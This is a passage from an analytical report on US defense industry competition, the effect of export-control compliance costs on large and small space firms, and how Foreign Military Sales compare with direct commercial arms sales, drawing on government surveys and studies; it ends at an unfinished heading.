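According to the same report, the Pentagon awarded between 50% and 58% of its contract dollars competitively each year from 2012 to 2020. For groups of products such as aircraft, ships and land vehicles, the rate was historically only 15% to 40%. By number of contract actions, the overall rate was above 90%, because the Pentagon makes many small purchases of products that many companies sell. The department acknowledged that studies had not found a strong link between consolidation and program prices. It also worried that suppliers would have less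 reason to innovate and that it would have no alternative if one of them failed.

Mergers with suppliers can also reduce competition. In 2018 the government allowed Northrop Grumman to buy Orbital ATK, one of two major makers of large solid rocket motors. Boeing later withdrew from the competition to build the replacement for the Minuteman III nuclear missile, leaving Northrop Grumman as the only bidder. Clark notes that one reported reason for the withdrawal was that Boeing's design depended on motors from Orbital ATK, which its rival now owned.

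Clark thought that having one bidder had probably saved at least a year and hundreds of millions of dollars, but said it remained to be seen whether costs would rise. In July 2024 the Pentagon estimated that the program, now called Sentinel, would cost about $141 billion, 81% more than it had estimated in 2020. It attributed most of the increase to launch facilities and other ground infrastructure, so a second bidder on the missile might not have prevented it.

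Clark's broader objection is that competition has its own drawbacks. The Army spent perhaps one to two years on an open competition for an armored vehicle based on the Bradley, and chose BAE, which already made the Bradley. In 2019 it received only one entry for another fighting vehicle and canceled the competition, hoping to attract more, which set the program back by at least two to three years.

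The Pentagon still does little to find out what effects mergers have. GAO's *Defense Industrial Base* (2023) found that the Pentagon assessed an average of 40 defense mergers a year between fiscal 2018 and 2022, out of roughly 400 by its last published count. The office responsible had two or three staff. Officials considered competition in all nine assessments that GAO examined, innovation in one, and national security as a separate question in none. They generally did not check afterwards whether the risks they had identified materialized. This is one reason the evidence on the mergers' effects is still thin 25 years later.

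### The companies that left

The number of companies holding Pentagon prime contracts fell from 67,768 in fiscal 2015 to 48,476 in fiscal 2022. Mergers explain little of this. Hyatt and Everhart (2024), in *The “Shrinking” Defense Industrial Base*, surveyed about 45,000 contractors that appeared to have left, and 679 confirmed that they had and gave a reason. Three-quarters of the respondents were small, with annual revenue below $5 million and fewer than 50 employees. Their main reasons were:

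| Reason | Share of the 679 |
|---|---|
| Stopped bidding because of something about working with the Pentagon | 24% |
| Still bidding, but without a current contract | 19% |
| Contract was only ever a one-time job | 11% |
| Pentagon stopped asking for the product or service | 11% |
| Now works only as a subcontractor | 9% |
| Merged, but still sells to the Pentagon | 3% |

In a survey about selling to the Pentagon, companies with complaints about it most often named its bureaucracy (81 mentions) and the process of bidding for contracts (74). Cybersecurity rules, which get a lot of attention in Washington, had 18 mentions. Export licensing was not among the categories, though the survey did not cover sales to foreign buyers.

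These answers may not represent everyone who left. Hyatt and Everhart received 1,037 responses to almost 90,000 emails, about 1%, and companies with a grievance may have been more willing to reply. The small margin of error for a sample this size assumes that the people who answered resemble those who did not.

Hyatt and Everhart estimate that the usual method overstates exits from the defense industry by about half. That method identifies companies by their registration numbers in contract databases, and by its count Lockheed Martin Corporation has left the industry 44 times. Some of the adjustment depends on definitions, because it treats unsuccessful bidders and subcontractors as still part of the industry. The abstract of the journal version, Hyatt and Everhart (2025), omits the estimate. An index from the research center where both work shows meaningful competition that has been stable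 over time, according to George Mason University's *Defense companies not ‘exiting’ market at such a fast rate* (2025).

The total can stay stable even if new companies cannot win contracts for whole weapon systems, which they would need to do to challenge a prime like Lockheed Martin. Losing a small caterer or office supplier makes that challenge no easier or harder.

### Can newcomers displace the primes?

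SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had to sue to compete for military satellite launches. In 2006 Boeing and Lockheed Martin had combined their military launch businesses in a joint venture, United Launch Alliance, which soon launched nearly all large military satellites. In April 2014 SpaceX sued over an Air Force plan to buy up to 36 rocket cores from the venture without competition. It dropped the lawsuit in January 2015, after the Air Force agreed to open more launches to bidding. Ten years later, the Space Force assigned SpaceX 28 launches, worth about $5.9 billion, of the 54 planned in its most demanding category. United Launch Alliance got 19, and Blue Origin, another newcomer, got seven.

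A table in the Pentagon's 2022 report lists only Boeing and Lockheed Martin as makers of expendable launch vehicles. SpaceX may be missing because it reuses its boosters. A reader of the table would conclude that competition in rocket launches had collapsed for good, when SpaceX was already overtaking the incumbents.

In 2016 Palantir, a data-analysis company, sued over the Army's plan to pay a contractor to develop a new intelligence system. Palantir argued that it already sold software that could do the job. The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 requires agencies to consider commercial products before paying for new ones. The Court of Federal Claims ruled that the Army had not done this properly, and an appeals court agreed in 2018. The ruling gave Palantir only the right to compete, but the company beat Raytheon for the work in 2019. Carril and Duggan thought the same law was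 unlikely to affect their results for the 1990s, because they expected little defense spending to go to commercial products. By August 2025 the Army had signed an agreement to buy up to $10 billion of Palantir's software and services over ten years.

Anduril, founded in 2017, develops much of its equipment with its own money before offering it to the Pentagon. In April 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics, an established drone maker, over Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman to build and test its first uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside fighters. In 2025 Anduril also took over the Army's troubled headset program from Microsoft.

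All three companies had investors who could support them through years without a major defense contract, and SpaceX and Palantir could also afford to sue their main prospective customer. Few of the companies in the exit survey could have afforded the wait or a lawsuit. The newcomers also entered markets where commercial technology was useful or the product was new. None has built a nuclear submarine. To make a credible bid for one, a company would first need a shipyard costing billions of dollars.

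Their contracts are still small beside those of the primes. Even if the Army spends the full $10 billion with Palantir, that is an average of $1 billion a year, while Lockheed Martin received $44.5 billion in fiscal 2022 alone. The largest contractors' share of Pentagon contract dollars has gone down as well as up since 1990:

| Fiscal year | Share | Companies counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
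| 1990 | 21.7% | Five largest | Carril and Duggan |
| 2000 | 31.3% | Five largest | Carril and Duggan |
| 2010 | 23.8% | Top contractors | Carril and Duggan |
| 2016 | 30.2% | Top contractors | Carril and Duggan |
| 2019 | 32% | Six largest, including BAE Systems | Clark |
| 2022 | 30.3% | The five primes | Nicastro |

These figures predate the newcomers' largest recent awards. The share rose in the 1990s, had fallen most of the way back by 2010, and then climbed again. New weapons makers probably did not cause the fall, because SpaceX and Palantir were still small suppliers to the Pentagon and Anduril did not yet exist.

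Removing incumbents by force could speed up entry, but performance could suffer. *Antitrust Enforcement and Product Market Dynamics*, by Brogaard, Coviello and colleagues, examines 308 antitrust cases involving government purchases that the Justice Department filed between 2001 and 2021. After a case was filed, other contractors in the same markets won about 10% more government contracts, and small businesses gained the most. These gains outlasted the three years for which the government typically bars an offender from bidding. But performance on complex projects got worse, as measured by delays, cost overruns and renegotiations. The cases cover all federal purchasing and mostly concern misconduct such as collusion, so they are only a rough guide to what would happen if the government broke up a prime contractor.

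Recent reforms try to make entry easier without removing existing contractors. An executive order of April 2025 told the Pentagon to prefer commercial products and faster types of contract, and to review major programs running more than 15% late or over budget. In November 2025 the Pentagon announced that it would put one executive in charge of each group of related programs and try to keep two qualified suppliers for critical parts of a program into early production. The defense policy act for fiscal 2026 raised the contract value at which companies must provide certified cost data from $2.5 million to $10 million. This addresses a complaint in the exit survey about cost and pricing rules, though these ranked well behind bureaucracy. Another executive order, in January 2026, targeted incumbents and sought to stop underperforming contractors from buying back their own shares.

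It is too early to say how much this has changed. MITRE's *State of Warfighting Acquisition Survey* (2026) asked 1,235 people in March 2026 about the Pentagon's buying system, and 77% expected qualified newcomers to take part despite the barriers. A year earlier, 76% said excessive barriers were likely to discourage newcomers or drive them out. The questions differed, so the results do not show that opinion reversed. MITRE reports that complicated and inflexible processes remain the main obstacle.

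Deliveries have not sped up either. Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reports that the average time to deliver a major weapon has risen to more than 12 years. That figure is the total delivery time, not the delay, as the headline wrongly states. The article covers GAO's annual review, which found that some programs had started on a fast-track process with technology that was not ready for it. Many of the weapons in the review were under development long before 2025, so their delays do not show whether the new rules work.

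## Do export controls weigh less on large contractors than on small ones?

Two government surveys of the American space industry found that small suppliers spend a much larger share of their foreign sales on export-control compliance than prime contractors do. This gives the second of the five claims fairly good support. But despite their lighter compliance burden, prime contractors also reported losing foreign customers to European rivals that did not have to follow American rules.

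### How a fixed cost favors size

Some compliance costs hardly depend on how much a company exports. A firm that sells one controlled valve abroad has to register, classify it and employ someone who knows the rules, just like a firm that sells ten thousand, though the larger exporter will probably need more licenses. Let F be the fixed part of a company's annual compliance cost, v the part that rises with each dollar of sales, and S its foreign sales. Its compliance burden is then

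(F + v × S) / S = F/S + v

The fixed cost of compliance takes up a smaller share of foreign sales as those sales grow. If compliance costs a fixed $150,000 plus 0.5% of foreign sales, a company with $1.5 million in foreign sales would spend 10.5% of them on compliance, while a company with $150 million would spend 0.6%.

A rule that costs a large company money can still leave it better off if the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Suppose two American companies can each make a part for $100, and competition keeps the price close to that. A new rule adds $1 to the large company's cost and $8 to the small company's. The small company now loses money on any sale below $108, so the large one can charge just under $108 and earn almost $7 on each part, up from almost nothing.

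This works only if the two companies compete for the same order and the buyer cannot buy from anyone else. If a European company offers the part for $103 and needs no American license, the large company can earn at most $2. If the European price is $100, the large company cannot match it without losing money.

### What compliance cost each tier

The most detailed figures come from a space industry survey that the Commerce Department ran for the Air Force in early 2007. Of the 274 companies and business units surveyed, 202 replied. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) breaks down their answers by tier. Tier 1 consisted of 40 companies that sold satellites, launches or satellite services to the final customer, a much broader group than the five primes.

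| 2006 | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in the survey | 40 | 82 | 80 |
| Foreign sales | $2.8 billion | $995 million | $123 million |
| Compliance burden | 1.1% | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| Compliance staff per company | 4.25 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Foreign sales per compliance employee | $16.6 million | $6.4 million | $1.3 million |

Multiplying the burden by foreign sales gives the amount that each tier spent:

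- Tier 1: 0.011 × $2.8 billion = $30.8 million
- Tier 2: 0.019 × $995 million = $18.9 million
- Tier 3: 0.077 × $123 million = $9.5 million

In 2006, Tier 1 therefore sold about 23 times as much abroad as Tier 3 but spent only about three times as much on compliance. Between 2003 and 2006, Tier 3's burden ranged from 6.2% to 8.0%, while Tier 1's never exceeded 1.5%.

The staffing figures show the same pattern. Tier 1 companies had more compliance staff, but they averaged about 2,000 employees, compared with 182 in Tier 3, so compliance staff made up roughly three times as large a share of the workforce in Tier 3. Each compliance employee in Tier 1 supported about 13 times as much in foreign sales as each one in Tier 3. The study gives a ratio of 16 to 1, which fits its four-year averages better than the 2006 figures. Most small companies had no compliance staff and hired outside experts when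 they needed them. These numbers are rough, because the averages per company imply about 420 compliance employees across the industry, while the study puts the total at about 220.

The survey also suggests that the fixed cost may arise with each license application. Companies submitted 1,205 ITAR license applications in 2006, of which 613 came from Tier 1 and 239 from Tier 3. Dividing each tier's compliance spending by its applications gives about $50,000 per application in Tier 1, $54,000 in Tier 2 and $40,000 in Tier 3. Those amounts are fairly similar, but Tier 1 had about $4.6 million in foreign sales for each application, compared with about $515,000 in Tier 3.

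This suggests that much of the cost comes from each license rather than from being an exporter. If so, small companies have a higher burden mainly because each of their sales is smaller, and a large company that exported many cheap parts would have much the same problem. The calculation is approximate because the spending also covers goods under the EAR and a single license can cover several shipments.

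The State Department denied only about 1% of applications. Tier 3's denial rate was just over 1.8%, or about four denials a year on 239 applications. Delay was a bigger problem. An American company often needs a technical assistance agreement from the State Department before it can bid or hold technical discussions with a foreign customer. The average time to approve one rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 days in 2006.

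### Is the gap really about size?

Tier is only a rough guide to size. In 2006, 15% of Tier 1 companies had less than $5 million in space sales, and 10% of Tier 3 companies had $50 million or more.

A more serious problem is that the tiers sold different things. Services, mostly telecommunications such as satellite television and leased satellite capacity, made up about 85% of Tier 1's foreign sales, while spacecraft and components made up 77% of Tier 3's. If those services needed few licenses, they would make Tier 1's burden look lower than it was for hardware. In the extreme case, if all of Tier 1's compliance spending went to the other 15% of its foreign sales (about $420 million in 2006), the burden on those sales would have been about 7%, close to Tier 3's overall figure.

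That case is too extreme, since ITAR also covers many services, but it shows why the difference between 1.1% and 7.7% probably overstates the advantage of being large. Comparing large and small companies that sell the same product would settle the matter, but the study does not do this.

The burden also applied to a small part of most companies' business. Tier 3 earned only about 6% of its space revenue abroad, so compliance cost it about 0.5% of all its space sales. For Tier 1 the figure was about 0.08%. No company reported laying anyone off because of export controls. Among the publicly traded companies, 77% of those in Tier 3 had a low-risk financial rating, compared with 54% in Tier 1, mainly because satellite service companies in Tier 1 had heavy debts and start-up costs.

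Still, companies in the lower tiers were more pessimistic about selling abroad. In Tier 1, 68% of companies expected their foreign sales to grow between 2008 and 2012, while 72% in Tier 3 expected theirs to stay flat or fall. The large companies in Tier 1 were just as likely as those in Tier 3 to have considered selling only to American customers after bad experiences with licensing, and about a quarter in each tier had done so. But when companies changed their business model, those in Tier 1 tended to put more resources into international sales, while those in the lower tiers tended to concentrate on the domestic market.

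### Suppliers are not usually rivals

Large companies do not necessarily gain even if small ones bear a heavier burden. A Tier 3 company that makes optics or coatings generally does not compete with a satellite manufacturer, and may well sell to one. In that case, the supplier could pass its compliance costs on to the manufacturer, and they could end up in the price of the satellite. Often the supplier avoids these costs altogether, because the manufacturer builds the part into a satellite and applies for the export license itself.

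Compliance costs could protect established suppliers from new ones, or make it harder for suppliers to become prime contractors. The survey tests neither possibility. Space Foundation's *ITAR and the U.S. Space Industry*, a 2008 paper from a group that promotes the industry, calls the cost of compliance a barrier to entry for small firms. It draws partly on the foundation's own poll, in which smaller companies were more likely to report harm from ITAR. But no question in the published results had more than 24 answers.

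CSIS also convened a working group on the subject, with members from Lockheed Martin and several smaller companies. *Written Testimony for Pierre Chao* (Chao, 2009), given to Congress on the group's behalf, said that the second and third tiers were suffering most because they had fewer resources for licensing and depended more on having a wide range of customers. The group relied heavily on the Air Force and Commerce survey, so its conclusion does not independently confirm the survey's results.

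Some export-control requirements mainly affect large deals. The Pentagon may send monitors to technical meetings and launches, and one Tier 1 company said that the extra expense, more than $300,000, could be enough to lose an international program. The government must also notify Congress of the most valuable sales, which include most communications satellites but would not include a supplier's sale of a $50,000 component. Another Tier 1 company said that this notification added at least two months to licensing.

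### The 1999 satellite law

Large satellite makers had a particular reason to dislike ITAR, because their own conduct had helped bring their products under it. After commercial communications satellites moved to the Commerce Department's rules in 1996, a congressional committee investigated the failed launch of an American-built Intelsat satellite on a Chinese Long March rocket. Engineers from two American manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, had reviewed the Chinese account of the failure, disagreed with it and suggested other possible causes.

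The Pentagon concluded that the two companies' advice had very likely led China to the real fault. Since rockets and ballistic missiles use much of the same technology, the advice looked like help for China's missile program. The Pentagon also found that the companies had provided a defense service without a license, which it considered a serious violation. Congress responded to this and other incidents with a provision in the fiscal 1999 defense policy act that returned commercial satellites and related equipment to the Munitions List on March 15, 1999, the opposite of what the industry had lobbied for.

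The law also affected suppliers. Chao explained that once a satellite was legally a munition, every part of it was one too, even a bolt. People who helped draft the law told the working group that they had not intended this. A company making an ordinary component for a television satellite had to follow the same rules as one making a component for a missile.

### Lost customers and "ITAR-free" satellites

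American manufacturers lost a large part of the world market over the next few years. Their share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, or 42% with 2006 included. Counting the satellites that were launched shows a smaller decline, especially for those in geostationary orbit, which stay above one point on the equator:

| American share | Before the law | 1999–2001 | 2002–2006 |
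|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–98) | 52% | 42% |
| All commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 79% | 65% |
| Geostationary communications satellites launched | 72% (1994–98) | 66% | 62% |

Several things besides ITAR contributed to the decline. In the late 1990s American companies were building large constellations of low-orbit satellites, such as Iridium and Globalstar, which raised the American share at the start of the comparison. Figures for geostationary satellites, which exclude these constellations, show a fall of only ten points. Some of the decline also came too early for the law to explain all of it. Satellites take years to build, so some launched between 1999 and 2001 may have been licensed under the old rules. European governments were also investing directly in their commercial satellite makers. American rocket companies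 lost half their share of the international launch market over a similar period, a loss the Air Force study attributes mainly to price competition.

The companies estimated that ITAR licensing cost them $2.35 billion in sales between 2003 and 2006, an average of $588 million a year. American revenue from satellite manufacturing fell from an average of $6.6 billion a year in 1996–98 to $4.2 billion in 2002–06. Even if all the reported losses were in manufacturing, they would explain only about a quarter of that $2.4 billion drop. But the estimate leaves out customers who never approached an American company, and these may have been the larger loss.

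Some foreign buyers were avoiding American products. European suppliers began to advertise parts and satellites as "ITAR-free", meaning they contained nothing on the Munitions List. The maker of a European satellite with even one controlled American part would need Washington's permission to sell it to another country or launch it from China. According to the Space Foundation, several European governments were paying for a small telecommunications satellite that would come in two versions, with and without ITAR-controlled parts. The version without them was expected to cost more, but its buyers could avoid licensing delays and use cheap Chinese rockets.

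More than a third of the companies in the 2007 survey said ITAR-free products had affected them (31% in Tier 1, 44% in Tier 2 and 33% in Tier 3). Some said the European Space Agency had told European companies to find non-American suppliers and had paid for the development of competing products. The agency may have wanted to support European industry anyway, and American companies often complained of "buy European" policies. But ITAR gave European buyers a commercial reason to buy European products, which their governments already favored.

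Young, who chaired the CSIS group with Chao and William Ballhaus, argued in *Record Testimony* (2009) that the controls had encouraged other countries, including India, to build up their own space industries sooner than they otherwise would have. He wanted to take commercial communications satellites off the Munitions List and keep controls on the few technologies critical to national security. The main trade association for large aerospace companies endorsed the group's report, according to *AIA backs study that claims export controls have hurt the satellite business* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2008).

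ITAR covered 87% of Tier 1's exports, compared with 28% of Tier 2's and 42% of Tier 3's, so by this measure large companies were the most exposed to it. The remaining exports came under the EAR or other rules. These percentages are based on each company's top five foreign markets and cover only about $5 billion of the industry's $14 billion in foreign sales, so they may not apply to the rest. They do suggest why export controls could still hurt satellite makers whose compliance burden was low. Companies reported ITAR-related losses equal to about 18% of their sales under ITAR licenses, compared with about 0.3% for the EAR.

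Satellite buyers had a good alternative outside the United States, so the large companies had little chance to profit from their smaller rivals' higher costs. Europe's share of commercial communications satellites rose from 9% to 23%.

### The larger survey of 2014

The Commerce Department's later survey covered 2009 to 2012 and had 3,780 respondents, including universities and government agencies as well as companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that 995 of them, or 26%, had used the export control system for space products or services. The share rose with size, from 18% of organizations with annual sales below $10 million to 47% of very large ones. Part of the difference may be harmless, because small organizations' larger customers often handle the licensing for them.

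About 35% of the 995 said they had lost sales to foreign competitors because of export controls. The survey asked for ranges, which add up to between $988 million and $2 billion over the four years. Most of the organizations that reported a loss put it below $2 million. But 34 reported losses above $10 million, and two of these reported more than $100 million. Those 34 must account for at least $520 million, over half of the lower total:

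2 × $100 million + 32 × $10 million = $520 million

The Bureau does not give the size of these 34 organizations, but few small companies could have lost that much. Larger companies therefore probably accounted for most of the dollar losses, though a $1 million loss could do more damage to a small company.

Respondents complained most often about giving up opportunities to export. Under ITAR, 336 respondents had avoided exporting products or services, and 201 had done so under the EAR. One large company turned down an order for magnets from a Canadian satellite supplier because it could not be sure the magnets were free of controls, even though the customer said they were. Other companies found that buyers were avoiding them, and one described itself as "the supplier of last choice" for customers in allied countries.

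Some companies avoided ITAR without giving up foreign sales. One respondent replaced ITAR-controlled items with products under the EAR. A very large company kept a full production line in France to serve all its customers outside the United States, and 19 respondents had moved some production or research abroad. Few small companies could afford a factory in France. A very small maker of satellite thrusters was instead working with European and Japanese companies that wanted to license its technology and build their own thrusters. Licensing brings in some revenue now but may create competitors later.

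The same Bureau of Industry and Security survey asked companies to rank the issues that most affected their long-term survival, from a list of 27. According to a companion report, export controls came 15th for small businesses and seventh for larger companies. The controls could still weigh more heavily on small businesses, which may have ranked them lower because exports made up only 2% of their space sales, compared with 12% for larger companies.

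Export controls may be part of the reason small businesses export so little, but most of the gap between them and other companies would probably remain without the controls. The gap is not much narrower when products unrelated to space are included, even though many of those can be exported freely. Across all products, small businesses made 7% of their sales abroad, compared with an average of 34% for all companies. Small companies also have less money for foreign sales offices, translation and travel.

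Both surveys relied on companies' own accounts. Respondents had an incentive to emphasize the harm, because many wanted looser rules and knew the government would read their answers. Some did not understand the rules they were describing. At least 27 of the 201 respondents that said they had avoided the EAR mentioned ITAR in their explanations. Others assumed the government would turn them down, although denials were rare. The 2014 survey listed eight harms and no benefits, so a company that had gained because a smaller rival stopped exporting had no obvious place to report it.

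The space industry may also be a poor guide to other parts of the defense industry. American makers of commercial satellites sell to many private customers and compete with several capable foreign makers. A government that wants a particular American fighter has fewer alternatives, especially if it already flies American aircraft, so the maker may lose fewer sales because of controls.

### Evidence from other industries

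Newer research uses trade and company records instead of opinions. In *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, a Census Bureau working paper, Basker and Kamal (2026) matched export transactions with the product codes that the government uses to administer its controls. They found that the share of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, and that the companies exporting controlled products have a skewed size distribution. The skew does not show that controls drove small firms out. A few very large companies account for much of American trade in general, so some skew would be expected even without controls.

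Basker and Kamal's evidence on the effects of controls comes from 2014, when the United States restricted certain exports to Russia. Some American companies had been selling those goods there and others had not, so they could use the change as a natural experiment. The restrictions made companies less likely to export the targeted goods to Russia. Affected companies also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

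Fixed costs may also explain the wider losses. A company that loses its Russian customers has fewer foreign sales over which to spread the cost of an export department, so some of its other markets may no longer be worth serving. Small exporters would be more vulnerable to this than large ones. But the restrictions closed off part of a market, whereas a company selling satellites to France mostly faced paperwork and delay, so the effects may differ.

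Large companies can lose heavily from export controls. In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study of controls on exports to China, Crosignani, Silva and colleagues found that affected American suppliers lost $130 billion in stock market value, and that their profitability and employment also fell. Publicly traded companies are seldom small, so these losses fell mostly on established firms.

Foreign competitors sometimes gain from export controls, as they did with satellites. *Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) found that American controls reduced American chip exports, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore increased.

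### What the satellite reforms changed

In early 2013 Congress restored the president's power to decide which satellites belonged on the Munitions List. The Pentagon then reviewed the list. It kept items that were inherently military, or that both gave the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage and were available almost exclusively from American companies. In February 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security described the plan to move everything else to the Commerce Control List, and the transfer began later that year.

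Commercial communications satellites moved to the Commerce Department's rules, as did less powerful imaging satellites, planetary probes and hundreds of thousands of specific parts. An ordinary bolt, for example, no longer counted as a munition just because it was designed for a television satellite. Spy satellites, missile-tracking satellites and 16 critical technologies stayed under ITAR.

Several of the changes reduced costs that had been hardest on small sales:

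- Companies no longer had to pay a registration fee before applying for a license, unless they also made products that remained under ITAR.
- They could apply before they had a purchase order, so they could offer a customer more certainty about delivery.
- Licenses lasted four years by default.
- Many items could go to NATO members and other close allies without an individual license, under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization.

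The last change was probably the most important for small companies, because much of their burden seems to come with each license. Of the 20 countries with the most foreign customers in the 2014 survey, 13 were eligible for the exception. The Bureau estimated that the reforms could affect 1,941 of the organizations it had surveyed. Of these, 1,288 were not using the export control system at the time, and 93% of that group were small businesses. These figures count organizations that made something that might qualify, so they are an upper limit on how many would start exporting. Many of the small businesses sold only to American customers for reasons other than export controls.

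The reforms did less to remove the appeal of ITAR-free satellites for customers who wanted a Chinese launch. The law that allowed the transfer also required officials to deny licenses to export the transferred items to China. European manufacturers that avoided controlled American parts could therefore still offer customers a Chinese launch, while American manufacturers could not.

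## Which firms have the easier routes to foreign buyers?

The primes make most of the major weapons that the U.S. government sells to foreign governments, but this seems to have more to do with what they make than with the export rules. The government-run route is usually slower than ordinary licensing, and many of the primes' best-selling weapons have to be sold through it. But it favors companies that already supply the Pentagon, so it is harder for newcomers to use. The third of the five claims, that primes get easier access to foreign buyers, is therefore only partly right.

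### A sale through the government

On September 17, 2026, the State Department approved a possible $24.3 billion sale of Lockheed Martin F-35 fighters to Saudi Arabia, according to Military Times' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026). In a Foreign Military Sale like this one, the US government buys the weapons from the contractor and resells them to the foreign government.

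The Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2025) describes the steps of a sale through the Pentagon. The buyer sends the Pentagon a letter of request, often after talks with American officials about what it needs, what it is allowed to buy and how it will pay. A military department or Pentagon agency then drafts an offer with a price, a delivery schedule and a payment plan, and the State Department decides whether the sale fits American policy. The buyer makes the agreement with the American government rather than with a contractor such as Lockheed Martin.

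The government must notify Congress of large sales before making a formal offer. For most countries, including Saudi Arabia, Congress gets 30 days' notice of any sale of major equipment worth $14 million or more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2020). For NATO members and five other close partners, the threshold is $25 million and the notice period is 15 days. Congress can block a sale by passing legislation. If it doesn't, the Pentagon signs the offer, and once the buyer accepts it and pays a deposit, the Pentagon can order the equipment.

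The contractor bears little of the risk of selling to a foreign customer, because its contract is with the Pentagon. The buyer gets the same contract protections as the American military, but by law it normally pays all the costs of the sale, including the US government's procurement costs, according to *International Defense Sales*.

Delay and cancellation are the contractor's main risks. In *Retooling U.S Arms Cooperation for a More Dangerous World*, Greenwalt (2025) told a Senate committee that decisions take years and that companies are reluctant to expand production for orders that may never come. Sales can fall through even after they reach Congress, as when Denmark abandoned a proposed $8.5 billion purchase of Patriot air defenses, according to the Stimson Center's *Emerging Trends in the Trump Approach to Security Cooperation* (2026).

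### A sale by the company

On July 2, 2025, the State Department notified Congress of a proposed change to an export license for military goods, technical data and services worth $100 million or more. This was a direct commercial sale, in which the company negotiates and signs the contract with the foreign buyer itself. These sales attract less attention because the government usually withholds the notifications at first to protect market-sensitive information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles* (2026).

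The department cannot issue a license for a sale this large until the congressional review period ends. It can approve the application, attach conditions, return it for correction or deny it. An export license normally lasts four years, while an agreement to provide services or to let a foreign company make American weapons can last ten.

The company carries more of the risk in a commercial sale. It might spend months negotiating and then fail to get the license, or agree to a fixed price and lose money. If the buyer doesn't pay, the company has no Pentagon contract to fall back on. In return, the company has more control over the schedule. NDIA (2025), a trade association with more than 1,700 corporate members, told Congress that commercial sales usually take months, while government sales take years. The association wants more weapons to be available commercially, but Greenwalt, who is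 critical of both routes, also says government sales take years.

Companies selling through the government have better access to American financing. In fiscal 2024, military aid for buying American weapons paid for $11.8 billion of these sales and other US programs for $9.2 billion, together about 18% of the total. In fiscal 2025, foreign governments paid for $75.9 billion of the $104.4 billion total, according to Legis1, a legislative news service. If American programs again paid for the rest, their share rose to about 27%. Foreign buyers can rarely use this money for commercial purchases. NDIA lists only ten countries that are eligible to do so, including Israel, Egypt and Jordan, and wants Congress to add more.

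The seller also gets help with marketing. American embassy staff work with foreign governments on what those governments want to buy through the Pentagon. The Commerce Department promotes American weapons abroad too, which can help with either kind of sale.

### Weapons that companies cannot sell themselves

The United States lets foreign buyers choose between the two routes for most weapons, but it reserves some for sales between governments. Until October 2025, the public list of these weapons consisted of 32 broad categories, including fighter aircraft, missiles and drones. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (2025), the Pentagon office that manages Foreign Military Sales, then announced new criteria. An item can go on the list for any of three reasons:

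- Its unauthorized disclosure could be expected to do "exceptionally grave damage" to a critical American military or intelligence advantage.
- A law, treaty or agreement requires a sale between governments.
- Only the US government supplies it, or it depends critically on government equipment, data or services.

In December 2025, the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (2025) published a list based on these criteria, with more than 80 entries. Most are specific weapons or parts of them, and the primes make many of the best known:

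| Company | Examples from the list |
|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | F-35 and F-16 fighters, THAAD missile defense, PAC-3 MSE interceptors |
| RTX | AMRAAM and AIM-9X air-to-air missiles, Tomahawk, Stinger |
| Boeing | F-15 and F/A-18 fighters, Apache helicopter, Harpoon missile |
| Northrop Grumman | E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft, Integrated Battle Command System |
| General Dynamics | Virginia-class submarine (with the shipbuilder HII), sensitive parts of the Abrams tank |
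| Others | Amphibious Combat Vehicle (BAE Systems), aircraft carrier launch system (General Atomics) |

Being on the list brings little advantage. It prevents Lockheed Martin from selling the F-16 directly but does not stop a Swedish or French company from offering a different fighter. Greenwalt notes that South Korea has sold weapons to Poland because it could deliver them sooner and with fewer restrictions.

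The 2025 revision may help newer companies more than the primes. The old list included drones, autonomous weapons and directed-energy weapons as whole categories, and the new one has none of these categories. Drone makers such as Anduril may therefore have gained a faster route to foreign buyers, while the primes' fighters and many of their missiles remain on the list. The gain is uncertain, because the government does not publish a more detailed version of the list and drone makers still need export licenses.

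### How much goes through each route

Commercial sales look about twice as large as government sales:

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Military Sales | $117.9 billion | $104.4 billion | −11.5% |
| Direct commercial sales (authorized) | $200.8 billion | $226.8 billion | +12.9% |
| Total | $318.7 billion | $331.2 billion | +3.9% |

Defense Archives' *United States arms sales experience continued growth in Fiscal Year 2025* and Defense Daily's *U.S. International Defense Sales Rose 4 Percent In Fiscal 2025* report these State Department figures. The new list cannot explain the shift toward commercial sales, because fiscal 2025 ended two weeks before the change.

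The commercial figure is what the government allowed companies to sell, which can be far more than they deliver. *US arms exports*, by CAAT, a British group that campaigns against the arms trade, puts commercial deliveries in fiscal 2024 at $2.5 billion. That comparison probably overstates the gap, because companies may ship goods years after getting a license and the authorized total also includes services, technical data and transfers between foreign countries. The gap also varies by country. In fiscal 2024 the government authorized $34.4 million in commercial sales to Algeria and recorded shipments of $19.5 million, according to *Direct Commercial Sales Authorizations to Foreign Countries and International Organizations* (2026).

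Notifications to Congress can overstate government sales too. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency tells officials to notify Congress of the largest version of a sale that is reasonably likely, so they don't have to notify it again if the price rises. The Stimson Center counted 117 notifications in calendar 2025, worth $104.2 billion in total, or about $890 million on average.

Notified commercial sales seem to be much smaller. The law firm Hogan Lovells counted 25 between October and December 2024, worth at least $982 million in total. That is an average of at least $39 million each, though the true average may be much higher.

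### The primes' share

Three figures give an idea of how much of this business goes to the primes, though each measures something different:

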